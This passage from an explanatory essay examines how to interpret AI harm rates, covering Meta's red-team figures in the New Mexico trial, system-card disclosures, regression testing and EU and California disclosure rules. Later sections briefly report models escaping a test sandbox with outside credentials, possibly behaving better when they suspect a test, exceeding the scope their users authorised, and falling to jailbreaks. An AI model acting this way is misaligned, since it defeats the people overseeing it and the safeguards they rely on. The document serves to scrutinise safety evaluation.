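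A reader who can ask the company only one question should probably ask how many tests it ran on this version and when it decided which to publish. Answering reveals no prompts, and in this example the answer accounts for the difference between 61% and 90%.

### The Meta figures: what was tested

A court case in New Mexico shows how the procedure works on a real figure, and how easily the first step can go wrong. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about children's safety on Facebook and Instagram. According to Poritz (2026), in *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*, Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards, and that it "did not deceive anyone". (The case is separate from the one in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion,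 its biggest fine ever* (2026), which is about Facebook privacy.)

On 16 February 2026 Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, told the court about an internal Meta red-teaming report dated 6 June 2025. It gave failure rates for three categories:

- 66.8% for "child sexual exploitation";
- 63.6% for "sex related crimes/violent crimes/hate";
- 54.8% for "suicide and self harm".

The news site Axios took these figures from video of the trial. The first version of its article, which survives as a repost on a discussion site, attributed them to Meta's "chatbots" and included no comment from Meta. It also mentioned Meta AI Studio, a tool for making personalised chatbots, released in July 2024. A reader would naturally have concluded that children were already using the product in the report.

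Axios has since changed the original page's headline to *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Later coverage added Meta's statement that the tests were the reason it never launched the product. But *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's university, NYU, still attributes the results to Meta's "AI chatbots".

Another report from the same day seems to conflict with Meta's statement, though both could be true. *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that McCoy told the court Meta had released its chatbot features without proper testing. Meta had chatbots on the market long before June 2025, and it could have released those too early and later held back a different product after testing it.

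The news accounts do not name the product, so Meta's statement is the best evidence of what it was. Meta benefits from the statement, but it is more credible than a general assurance because it makes a specific claim that the report could disprove. It leaves open the important question of whether the unreleased product used the same underlying model as chatbots that children could already use, or had little in common with them.

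### The Meta figures: prompts, judge and sample

The coverage identifies the three categories and describes a failure as breaking Meta's own content policies. McCoy referred to the severity of some "conversation types", which suggests at least some tests were conversations. The coverage omits who wrote the prompts, whether they were plain or adversarial, whether the testers posed as children, who or what judged the responses, how many attempts each prompt got, and which safeguards were on.

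It doesn't give the number of test cases either, but the percentages imply a minimum. If 66.8% is a simple share of cases, the smallest number that could produce it after rounding is 184 (123 of 184). The other two figures, 63.6% and 54.8%, could come from as few as 11 cases with 7 failures and 31 cases with 17 failures. All three percentages are also exact shares of 250 (167, 159 and 137 cases), though this may be a coincidence. The number of cases matters most for the 63.6% figure, whose 95% Wilson interval would be 35% to 85% with 11 cases and 57% to 69% with 250.

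The missing methods could move the highest figure a long way. In the table, each row changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | What 66.8% would mean |
|---|---|
| Only 22% of flagged responses were truly harmful, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety* | About 15% of responses were harmful |
| The judge was as accurate as the best one that Wan and colleagues tested | About 82% of responses were harmful |
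| Each prompt got ten responses, and one failure was enough | Between 6.7% and 66.8% of responses failed |
| The testers kept only the fifth of their prompts that had caused failures before, and the others never cause any | About 13% of the original prompts would fail |

None of these assumptions brings the figure close to zero. The failures could all be false alarms only if the judge flagged two-thirds of harmless responses. Even if only 22% of the at least 123 failures were genuine, that would leave about 27. The tested product therefore almost certainly produced some harmful responses. McCoy, who had access to the documents Meta turned over, said he would not want a user under 18 exposed to such material. His view is some evidence of severity, although the state had hired him, as Hughes (2026) notes in *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial*.

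Readers can infer very little from the figures about how often these failures happen. Axios originally wrote that the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation "nearly 70% of the time", which presents a share of test cases as a rate of failure in everyday use. Axios also used only the highest of three figures, whose simple average is about 62%. If Meta's account is correct, no member of the public used the product.

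These harm rates also don't support comparisons with another company's rate or between the three categories, since the prompts about suicide and self-harm may have been easier.

Other evidence is more relevant to the safety of the chatbots that Meta did release. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that reviews technology for families, assessed the version of Meta AI available to teenagers and rated its AI companions unsafe for users under 18. That conclusion may well be right, but the 66.8% figure adds little support for it unless the unreleased product was similar to the released ones.

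The strongest claim that survives is roughly this: *in June 2025 an internal Meta report recorded that a product under test had broken the company's content policies in more than half of the test cases in each of three categories, and Meta says it never launched that product.*

For the lawsuit, the claim about what Meta knew may matter more. If a company tells parents that a product is safe after its own staff have reported a high failure rate, the report shows what the company had been told, even if the responses were poorly judged and the sample was small. But this claim also depends on which product was tested, because a report on an unreleased product doesn't show what Meta knew about the products children were using.

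### What the court record adds

The jury found against Meta on 24 March 2026. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that jurors agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and that the penalty was $375 million. The state's case relied on an undercover investigation in which agents posed as children on Meta's platforms. The verdict doesn't show whether the red-team figures influenced anyone.

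A judge then decided the rest of the case and explained his reasons at length. New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) does not mention the red-team report or its percentages. It cites McCoy's testimony of 12 and 13 February about addictive design, but not his testimony of 16 February. For its finding that people can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions, it relies on a different expert, Brian Levine, who studies online child exploitation.

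The court did not find that Meta's chatbots fail 67% of the time. The judge did not necessarily reject the figures, though, since a court doesn't have to discuss every exhibit. *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the New Mexico Department of Justice's summary of its victory, doesn't mention chatbots or the red-team figures either.

The gaps may still be filled. Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) lists the trial as recorded in full, so a researcher with access to the video could check what McCoy said and what the court saw on screen. Even one page of the report's methods would probably fill more of the gaps than all the news coverage has.

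### Are unfavourable figures more believable?

Many people would trust Meta's 66.8% more than a flattering figure from the same company. Lawyers and journalists often call an unflattering figure like this an admission against interest, reasoning that people rarely invent facts that hurt them.

This argument has some merit, because a company that wanted good publicity would not choose to release a 66.8% failure rate. Meta did not publish the report to attract customers, and it apparently did not volunteer its chatbot records. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that the state won a dispute in November 2025 over including those records in the case.

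Meta has also published figures that make it look better. Its Community Standards Enforcement Reports give the "prevalence" of content that breaks its rules, which raises a similar problem even though it is not a harm rate for an AI system. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that these reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found the reports insufficient to inform the public of the risks to young users. A company has little commercial reason to look for the harmful posts that its detector misses.

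However, a statement counts as an admission against interest only if it hurt the people who made it *when they made it*. A red team's job is to find failures, so a high failure rate shows that the team has done its work, and it may help the team argue for more staff or a later launch. The figure embarrassed Meta only when outsiders saw it. Publicity is less likely to influence an internal report like this one, but the red team had other reasons to report a high rate.

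The most important of these affects the prompts, since testers who are looking for weaknesses choose prompts that are likely to provoke failure. Suppose an unsafe product would fail more than half of such a set 90% of the time, and an acceptable product would do so 60% of the time. Starting from even odds, a failure rate above 50% raises the probability that the product is unsafe only to 60%. If the prompts had been ordinary messages from teenagers, an acceptable product might fail that often only 5% of the time, and the same result would raise the probability to 95%. (These figures are invented too.)

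A litigant can also choose which document to show. In January 2026 the state filed other internal documents about chatbots. Meta spokesman Andy Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and argued that some of the same documents supported Meta, according to Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026). His complaint doesn't show that the June report was unusual. But if Meta had tested 20 products and the state presented the worst result, the figure would be biased upwards, for the same reason that a company's best result is biased downwards. Meta could address this by releasing the other results, and a reader may reasonably ask why it hasn't.

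An unfavourable internal figure is good evidence that testers found failures and that the company knew about them, and on those points it deserves more trust than a favourable public figure. It may not be better evidence of how common those failures would be in ordinary use.

### "Unpublished means worthless"

A low harm rate can be evidence of safety even when its methods are secret. In the earlier example, even a selected result raised the probability of safety from 50% to 61%, which is weak evidence. Some critics would ignore any such figure, but they would be right only if a company could find a good figure for an unsafe model as often as for a safe one. Companies rarely have that much freedom.

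The objection is also too broad. Without published methods, readers can't rely on most claims about frequency or comparison, but a high failure rate can still show that a failure happens, as Meta's does. A figure may also be strong evidence to people inside the company who know how the test worked. If Meta's account is right, the June results were strong enough evidence for it to cancel a launch, although outsiders can't use the same percentages to estimate any child's risk.

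Ignoring every figure from an unpublished test would also give companies less reason to disclose part of a test. A company that publishes its counts and the number of runs, but keeps its prompts secret, gives readers much more information than one that publishes only a percentage, yet neither would get any credit.

### "The developer knows its system best"

Developers often understand their own tests better than outsiders do. They know which version they tested, which filters were on and what went wrong last time. Outsiders make mistakes that developers would avoid, as Anthropic did when it tested OpenAI's models. In the New Mexico case, Meta knew what its report was about, but the journalists who first covered it apparently did not.

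But the reader gets only the one percentage that the developer chose to release, not the developer's knowledge. A company that knows enough to design a demanding test can also predict which prompts, judge and configuration will give a low figure. Experts also make mistakes, as OpenAI's trouble with its own automated judge showed.

It makes sense to defer to developers on specific facts that somebody could check, such as the version they tested, the number of prompts or whether a product was ever on sale, because a false statement about these could easily come to light. A summary such as "safe" or "2%" deserves much less deference, because many different tests would make it technically true. If a company does know its system best, it can also supply the missing details more easily than anyone else.

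## What laboratories disclose and which decisions their figures can support

A developer could fill most of the gaps described so far, because it has the prompts, the logs and the judge's verdicts. The largest developers fill some of these gaps in their system cards, though each omits different information.

### How system cards state a harm rate

Anthropic publishes absolute rates with margins of error. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29) of single requests that violated the company's policies, a harm rate of 1.24%. The harmless rate was 98.45% (± 0.46) in standard mode and 99.06% (± 0.36) when the model reasoned at length before answering.

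A reader can estimate the sample size from these margins. If they are ordinary 95% margins, each equals 1.96 standard errors, and for the standard mode

n ≈ 0.9845 × 0.0155 / (0.0046 / 1.96)² ≈ 2,770.

The same calculation gives about 2,760 responses for the second mode and 5,600 for both modes together, of which about 70 would be harmful. If Anthropic sent the same prompts in both modes, the 5,600 responses are not independent, and the overall margin of error is too narrow for a claim about similar prompts.

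OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" for GPT-6 Astra, the share of difficult conversations in which neither the model's response nor its actions broke OpenAI's policies. In the GPT-5.2 card of December 2025, OpenAI called its main metric "not_unsafe" and defined it by the model's output alone. An agent that gives an acceptable reply while carrying out a forbidden action could therefore pass under the old definition and fail under the new one.

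The system configuration also varies within the Astra card. OpenAI ran the main test without its system-level safeguards, but ran the tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections switched on. Comparing the two sets of scores to see whether Astra is safer with teenagers would partly measure those protections.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published in February 2026, gives safety scores as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. A one-point fall could mean that a harm rate dropped from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 39%. The scores come from automated tests, not from red teaming or human graders, and the card refers readers to an earlier card for the method.

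By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives absolute rates on public benchmarks. The model had a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm and an attack success rate of 0.33 on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. The tests are different from Anthropic's, so these rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures, which look much better. Outsiders can obtain xAI's prompts and try to reproduce the results.

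### Why the rates in successive cards don't form a trend

Claude Opus 4.5 had a harmless rate of 99.78% on Anthropic's single-turn test. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the AI commentator thezvi considered the test saturated at that rate, meaning too easy to be informative. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a rate of 97.84%. Someone who compared such figures from different cards might conclude that Anthropic's models are becoming much less safe.

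| Model | Published harm rate | Known features of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | English only; more policy areas and some new prompts since Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.22% | Close to saturation |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.16% | New category for illegal and controlled substances; other categories split or merged |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 16 policy areas and seven languages; no system prompt |

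The published rate rose about 24-fold from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.1. Some of the rise may be real, but a change in the test could account for much of it. According to *Section 8*, Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, whose harm rate was therefore about 0.8%. If the new category, illegal substances, made up a sixteenth of the prompts and Mythos Preview did as well as Opus 4.6 on everything else, a harm rate of about 23% in that category would explain the whole difference. Anthropic also gave requests about illegal substances as the main reason Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Opus 5 in September 2026, so this may be a difficult area for several Claude models.

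Comparisons within one card are safer, provided that the company runs the older model on the new test. OpenAI does this, but explains in the GPT-5.6 card that the values for older models come from recent snapshots. The predecessor in the table may therefore differ slightly from the model that customers received at launch.

### One jailbreak test against the checklist

The table applies the ten-item disclosure checklist to the section of OpenAI's Astra card on "static" jailbreaks, a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity.

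| Item | What OpenAI states | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The share of attacks that the model refused, with a warning that it does not represent real traffic; no counts in the text | Partly |
| 2. System configuration | The main model without production safeguards; nothing on the system prompt or sampling settings | Partly |
| 3. Prompts | Attacker models, such as one called GPT-Red, wrote them to defeat GPT models; half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data | Mostly |
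| 4. Attempts | Nothing on the number of responses per prompt | No |
| 5. Harm criterion | Whether the model refused to provide "unsafe assistance", without the full rule | Partly |
| 6. Judge validation | Nothing on who or what judged the responses, or how often the judge was wrong | No |
| 7. Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals, without the method | Mostly |
| 8. All runs performed | Nothing | No |
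| 9. Exclusions | Nothing | No |
| 10. Who ran and paid for the test | OpenAI tested its own model | Yes |

The section omits four of the eight essential items. The judge is probably the most important, because OpenAI's staff found in 2025 that judge errors explained most of an apparent gap between their models and Anthropic's on a jailbreak test.

OpenAI's disclosures about its prompts help readers interpret its results. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the failure rate was 8.5% for Astra and 41% for Sol. If OpenAI built those tests like the static set in the card, the attackers had been looking for weaknesses in older models, which biases the comparison in Astra's favour. OpenAI says it expected older models to score badly on the static set for this reason. Including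 an attacker that wasn't used in training helps to show that Astra has not just learned particular attacks, but it doesn't remove this bias.

This problem affects OpenAI's multi-turn test less because the attackers adapt to each model. Astra also did better than its predecessors on that test, which is good reason to think at least part of the improvement is real.

### How complete the reports are

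*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the STREAM reporting standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the paper's three authors independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then discussed disagreements, occasionally settling one by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object. One of the three authors, Tegan McCaslin, is also STREAM's lead author, which helps with interpreting the criteria but makes the assessment less independent.

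The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. By the same count, the best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice of all three companies would have met 16 of 23, eight of them fully. None of the reports gave an example question or full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and none specified a result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

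The researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so these scores provide little information about less open companies. They excluded red teaming, so the paper is only indirect evidence about harm rates. Companies may also have improved since then.

Google's earlier model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew criticism for its lack of detail on red teaming. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune this suggested that Google either had not finished testing or was withholding its results until the full release, but readers had no way to tell which explanation was right.

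The same ambiguity affects a count that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in October 2026. It covered 857 models released since 2021 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The Indian Express reports that only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had disclosures that didn't meet its definition, which excludes general statements that a company has tested a model.

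The companies may have privately tested many of the 813 models without publishing the results. The count also gives minor releases the same weight as flagships and doesn't measure the quality of a disclosure, so a statement such as "harmful in 2% of red-team tests" could qualify if it named the model. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for US developers. The leading US companies have published cards for some of their major models, but without the total number of models they released, readers can't tell from the SemiAnalysis report how much more these companies disclose.

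### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, about an update to GPT-5. The report covered conversations that showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o, depending on the category. OpenAI also disclosed that the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, a figure that companies seldom provide.

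Whether 74% agreement is good depends on how many responses the clinicians considered undesired. Kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician considered half of them undesired, but only about 0.19 if each considered a fifth undesired.

OpenAI reported the updated GPT-5's improvement on psychosis and mania in three ways. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from it than from GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in recent traffic fell by 65%. On an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compliance rose from 27% for the previous GPT-5 to 92%, so failures fell by 89%. These figures may all be correct, since they use different conversations, judges and baselines. But OpenAI based its headline claim, a reduction of 65% to 80% across the categories, on the traffic estimates, which outsiders are least able to check.

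Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, responded in the New York Times that the public deserved proof, not just the company's word. He also objected that OpenAI had published the share of users showing signs of distress without earlier rates for comparison. Later, in *GPT 5.5*, thezvi complained that a newer model's mental health scores measure whether a response broke OpenAI's policy instead of whether it helped or harmed the user.

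OpenAI has since expanded this testing. Its card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a year after the original figures, has separate sections for a benchmark called MentalHealthBench and for tests with adversarial simulated users.

### Catching a regression between versions

An imperfect harm rate is most useful to a company for comparing two versions of its model on the same test. OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare model generations, catch regressions and check that fixes work, according to РБК-Украина's Russian-language news report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

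Suppose the invented company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and a new version raises the true harm rate from 1.3% to 3%. The judge would report:

- old version: 0.80 × 1.3% + 0.01 × 98.7% = 2.0%;
- new version: 0.80 × 3.0% + 0.01 × 97.0% = 3.4%.

False alarms add about one percentage point to both rates, so they almost disappear when the company subtracts one from the other. A constant bias of this kind cancels. Missed responses don't cancel completely, because the judge misses a fifth of the additional harm too. In general,

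measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change.

Here the measured rise is 1.3 points and the true rise is 1.7. If the judge treats both versions alike and does better than guessing, the measured change will be in the right direction, unless chance variation reverses it. An odd mix of prompts can't create a change in the model, but it does determine which changes the test can detect.

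Chance is easier to rule out when both versions of a model answer the same prompts. If flagged responses rise from 20 to 30 out of 1,000, the totals alone don't show a clear difference. But suppose 15 prompts led to flagged responses from both versions, 5 from only the old one and 15 from only the new one. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

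OpenAI acted on its test results before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the company's statement that it adjusted both models' "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". To make that decision, OpenAI needed to know that the models had become easier to jailbreak, but the exact rate mattered less.

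Comparing two versions of a model does not cancel out a bias that affects one more than the other. OpenAI had to revise Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The judge can also introduce an uneven bias if it misclassifies a new version's unfamiliar style of refusal. Changing the prompts can have the same effect, and Anthropic did change them when it updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5.

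Anthropic ran five models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

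The fall is much too large to be chance, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 never suspected a test, and that Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly when it suspected one and as badly as Mythos 5.1 when it didn't. Mythos 5.2 would then have to suspect a test in 85% of scenarios for its rate to fall to 3.1%. Anthropic can compare this figure with its transcripts and calculate a separate rate for scenarios in which the model voiced no suspicion. Even that rate wouldn't settle whether suspicion explains the fall, because a model may suspect a test without saying so.

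A model that suspects it is being tested does not always look safer. *РБК-Украина* reports that OpenAI found in one study that models that reasoned more about how they would be graded followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

Tests can also become too easy to reveal a change. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 card that its recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so it planned to stop publishing those results and use a harder set. The answer format can also hide a difference. The STREAM comparison describes a virology test on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

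Small regressions can add up if a company compares each version only with the one before. Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, and then Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable to Opus 5. Both descriptions may be fair, but if the harm rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of ten releases, it would end up three points higher without any single increase looking serious. A company can guard against this by also comparing every new version with one fixed older model.

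### Deciding whether to release

A release decision depends on how much harm the model would cause, so the full error in the measured harm rate affects it. If the invented company would release its model only with a rate below 3%, the measured 2% would pass. But if the judge missed half of the harmful responses and rarely raised a false alarm, the true rate would be 3.8%. The same judge could still have shown correctly that the new version was worse than the old one.

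Companies don't usually base decisions on a harm rate alone. When OpenAI opened a public page of safety scores in May 2025, it described them as "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models evaluated as coding and computer-use agents. The model had also become worse at handling surveillance and influence operations in long conversations.

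The release wasn't necessarily reckless, because Anthropic ran the agent tests without its additional production safeguards. But this also means those tests can't justify the release by themselves. Anthropic's staff can look up much of the other information the decision requires, such as how often harmful requests get through with the safeguards on, but readers of the card mostly don't have access to it.

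A company needs less evidence to hold a model back than to release it. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. If the failures were serious enough, a few reproducible transcripts could justify that decision, whatever the overall failure rate.

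Outsiders can't check the figures behind OpenAI's decision to delay its flagship model. They don't know how many tests OpenAI ran, how often the model exceeded its authority or what rate would have been acceptable. As with Meta's unreleased product, the decision makes it more believable that the tests went badly, because the delay is expensive. It doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using, had a milder form of the same problem.

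System cards also create a selection effect, because companies publish them when they release models, and the results for a shelved model may never appear. Someone who reads only these cards will mostly see models that passed, and may underestimate how often a company's tests find something serious.

### Comparing itself with rivals

A laboratory's harm rate and a rival's usually each have their own unknown bias, so subtracting one rate from the other leaves the difference between the biases in the result.

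The effect is visible when both companies have tested the same model. OpenAI scored GPT-5.4 at 99.8% on one of its tests. *thezvi* considers this far too high for a realistic test and compares it with the same model's score in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7. A large gap between two such scores for one model has to come from the way the companies tested it. The gap can be used as a conversion factor for other models only if it is the same for all of them. On OpenAI's test, failures rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5, roughly 18-fold, but another company's test might show a much smaller change.

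Running the rival's model on the laboratory's own test removes some of these differences, but the prompts and the judge can still favour one model, as they did when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. If a laboratory wants to advertise a claim, it should have a third party run both released systems on new prompts and have people label a sample of each system's responses.

### Accepting a supplier's figure

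Laboratories buy safety filters and other components, and many companies build products on a laboratory's model. A buyer who receives a single harm rate from a supplier has no earlier result from the same test to compare it with, so even a constant bias does not cancel out.

The supplier may also have tested something different from what the buyer receives. *Help Net Security* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends an answer from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. A harm rate for the underlying model therefore isn't the rate for Fable, and a rate measured on Fable 5.1 may not apply to Fable 5.2, even if the safeguards are as robust as Anthropic says.

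The buyer should ask the supplier for the ten items on the checklist, then run a small test on the product it will use. Suppose the supplier claims a harm rate of 2% and the buyer tries 300 independent prompts of its own. At that rate, the buyer should expect about six harmful responses. If human reviewers confirm 15, the buyer has reason to doubt that the rate applies to its prompts, because a true rate of 2% would produce 15 or more only about one time in a thousand. The supplier's figure might still be accurate for the supplier's prompts, but the buyer would know not to rely on it.

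If the buyer finds six harmful responses across the 300 prompts, the supplier's claim is plausible, though the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. The buyer can also check for regressions without relying on the supplier's figures by keeping the prompts private and rerunning them after each update.

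## What regulators and courts can require and rely on

Unlike a buyer, who can only ask how a supplier measured a harm rate, a public authority may be able to demand the methods, prescribe the test, require an outside check or punish a company for a figure it can't support. Few governments have made such powers binding for AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying models, but only six in binding law. Two of those six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Across the sample, developers usually evaluate their own models.

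### Demanding the methods: the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning highly capable models whose failures could do widespread damage. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and a description of any red teaming. Neither provision sets a maximum harm rate.

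Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI). Those who don't follow it have to demonstrate some other adequate means. A company that signs the code writes a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. For a harm rate, the report has to include:

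- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
- the model versions and the system prompt;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and enough further samples if the Commission's AI Office asks for them;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had;
- the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

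This covers much of the ten-item disclosure checklist, but it doesn't specifically mention the number of attempts per prompt, the judge's error rates, discarded runs or missing verdicts. A careful company would include them in its account of how it ran and scored the test, but another could write a vague paragraph and claim to have complied. The word "relevant" also lets the company decide which results to hand over.

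Five random samples can reveal bad prompts but are of little use for checking the judge. If 30% of the invented company's prompts were not really harmful requests, there would be an 83% chance that the five included at least one of them (1 − 0.7⁵). But the judge flagged only 2% of the responses, so there is a 90% chance that the five include no flagged response (0.98⁵). The AI Office would need about 140 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would do better to ask for all 20 flagged responses and a random selection of the rest.

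The code's appendix on evaluations calls for valid, reproducible tests. It also covers elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must match the capabilities of likely attackers as well as the model's expected use. A one-attempt rate would therefore be inadequate where attackers can automate their requests. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. If a company reports harm rates for both, the AI Office can see how much the rate depends on the filters.

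All of this concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A company may have no duty under the code to report how often its chatbot gives bad advice about self-harm, unless it has identified that as a systemic risk.

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, while the public may see only a summary. The company normally has to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and supplies an interim report. Companies submit their reports through a platform that, according to the European Commission, keeps the information confidential. Article 55 extends that protection to trade secrets. A company's good reasons for hiding its prompts from the public may therefore not apply to the AI Office.

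### The Commission's requests for information

If a Model Report is vague, the European Commission's text of *Article 91* allows the Commission to request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request has to specify what information the Commission wants, so its wording matters. A provider could answer "Describe your red-team testing" with a paragraph of general reassurance. If the Commission instead asked for one row per response, with a prompt number, run number and verdict, officials could recompute the rate and count the runs.

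Companies have a reason to answer accurately, because the Commission can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

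The Commission soon used the power. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies received requests, many of them about copyright and training data. The Commission also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

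Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Commission asked what access companies give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. These questions are useful because a company's answers can be compared with what the evaluators report. The published accounts don't mention any request for the methods behind a particular harm rate.

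Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, did not at first name the AI developers the EU had questioned, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. It also says that both companies had volunteered documents after last summer's hacking incidents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The dispute would matter less for a harm rate in a Model Report, because documenting adversarial testing is an explicit duty.

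### Demanding the methods: California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, gives their results and states how much outside evaluators were involved.

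A summary can leave out most of the checklist because the law doesn't require counts, prompts, a scoring rule or a margin of error. "Harmful in 2% of red-team tests" might count as a result. The law also covers a narrow subject, catastrophic risk, which means a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A harm rate for requests about nerve agents may fall under the law, but one for requests about eating disorders almost certainly doesn't.

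SB 53 handles secrecy well. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information it removed and why. An outsider can therefore see that something is missing, and the state can later ask for the original.

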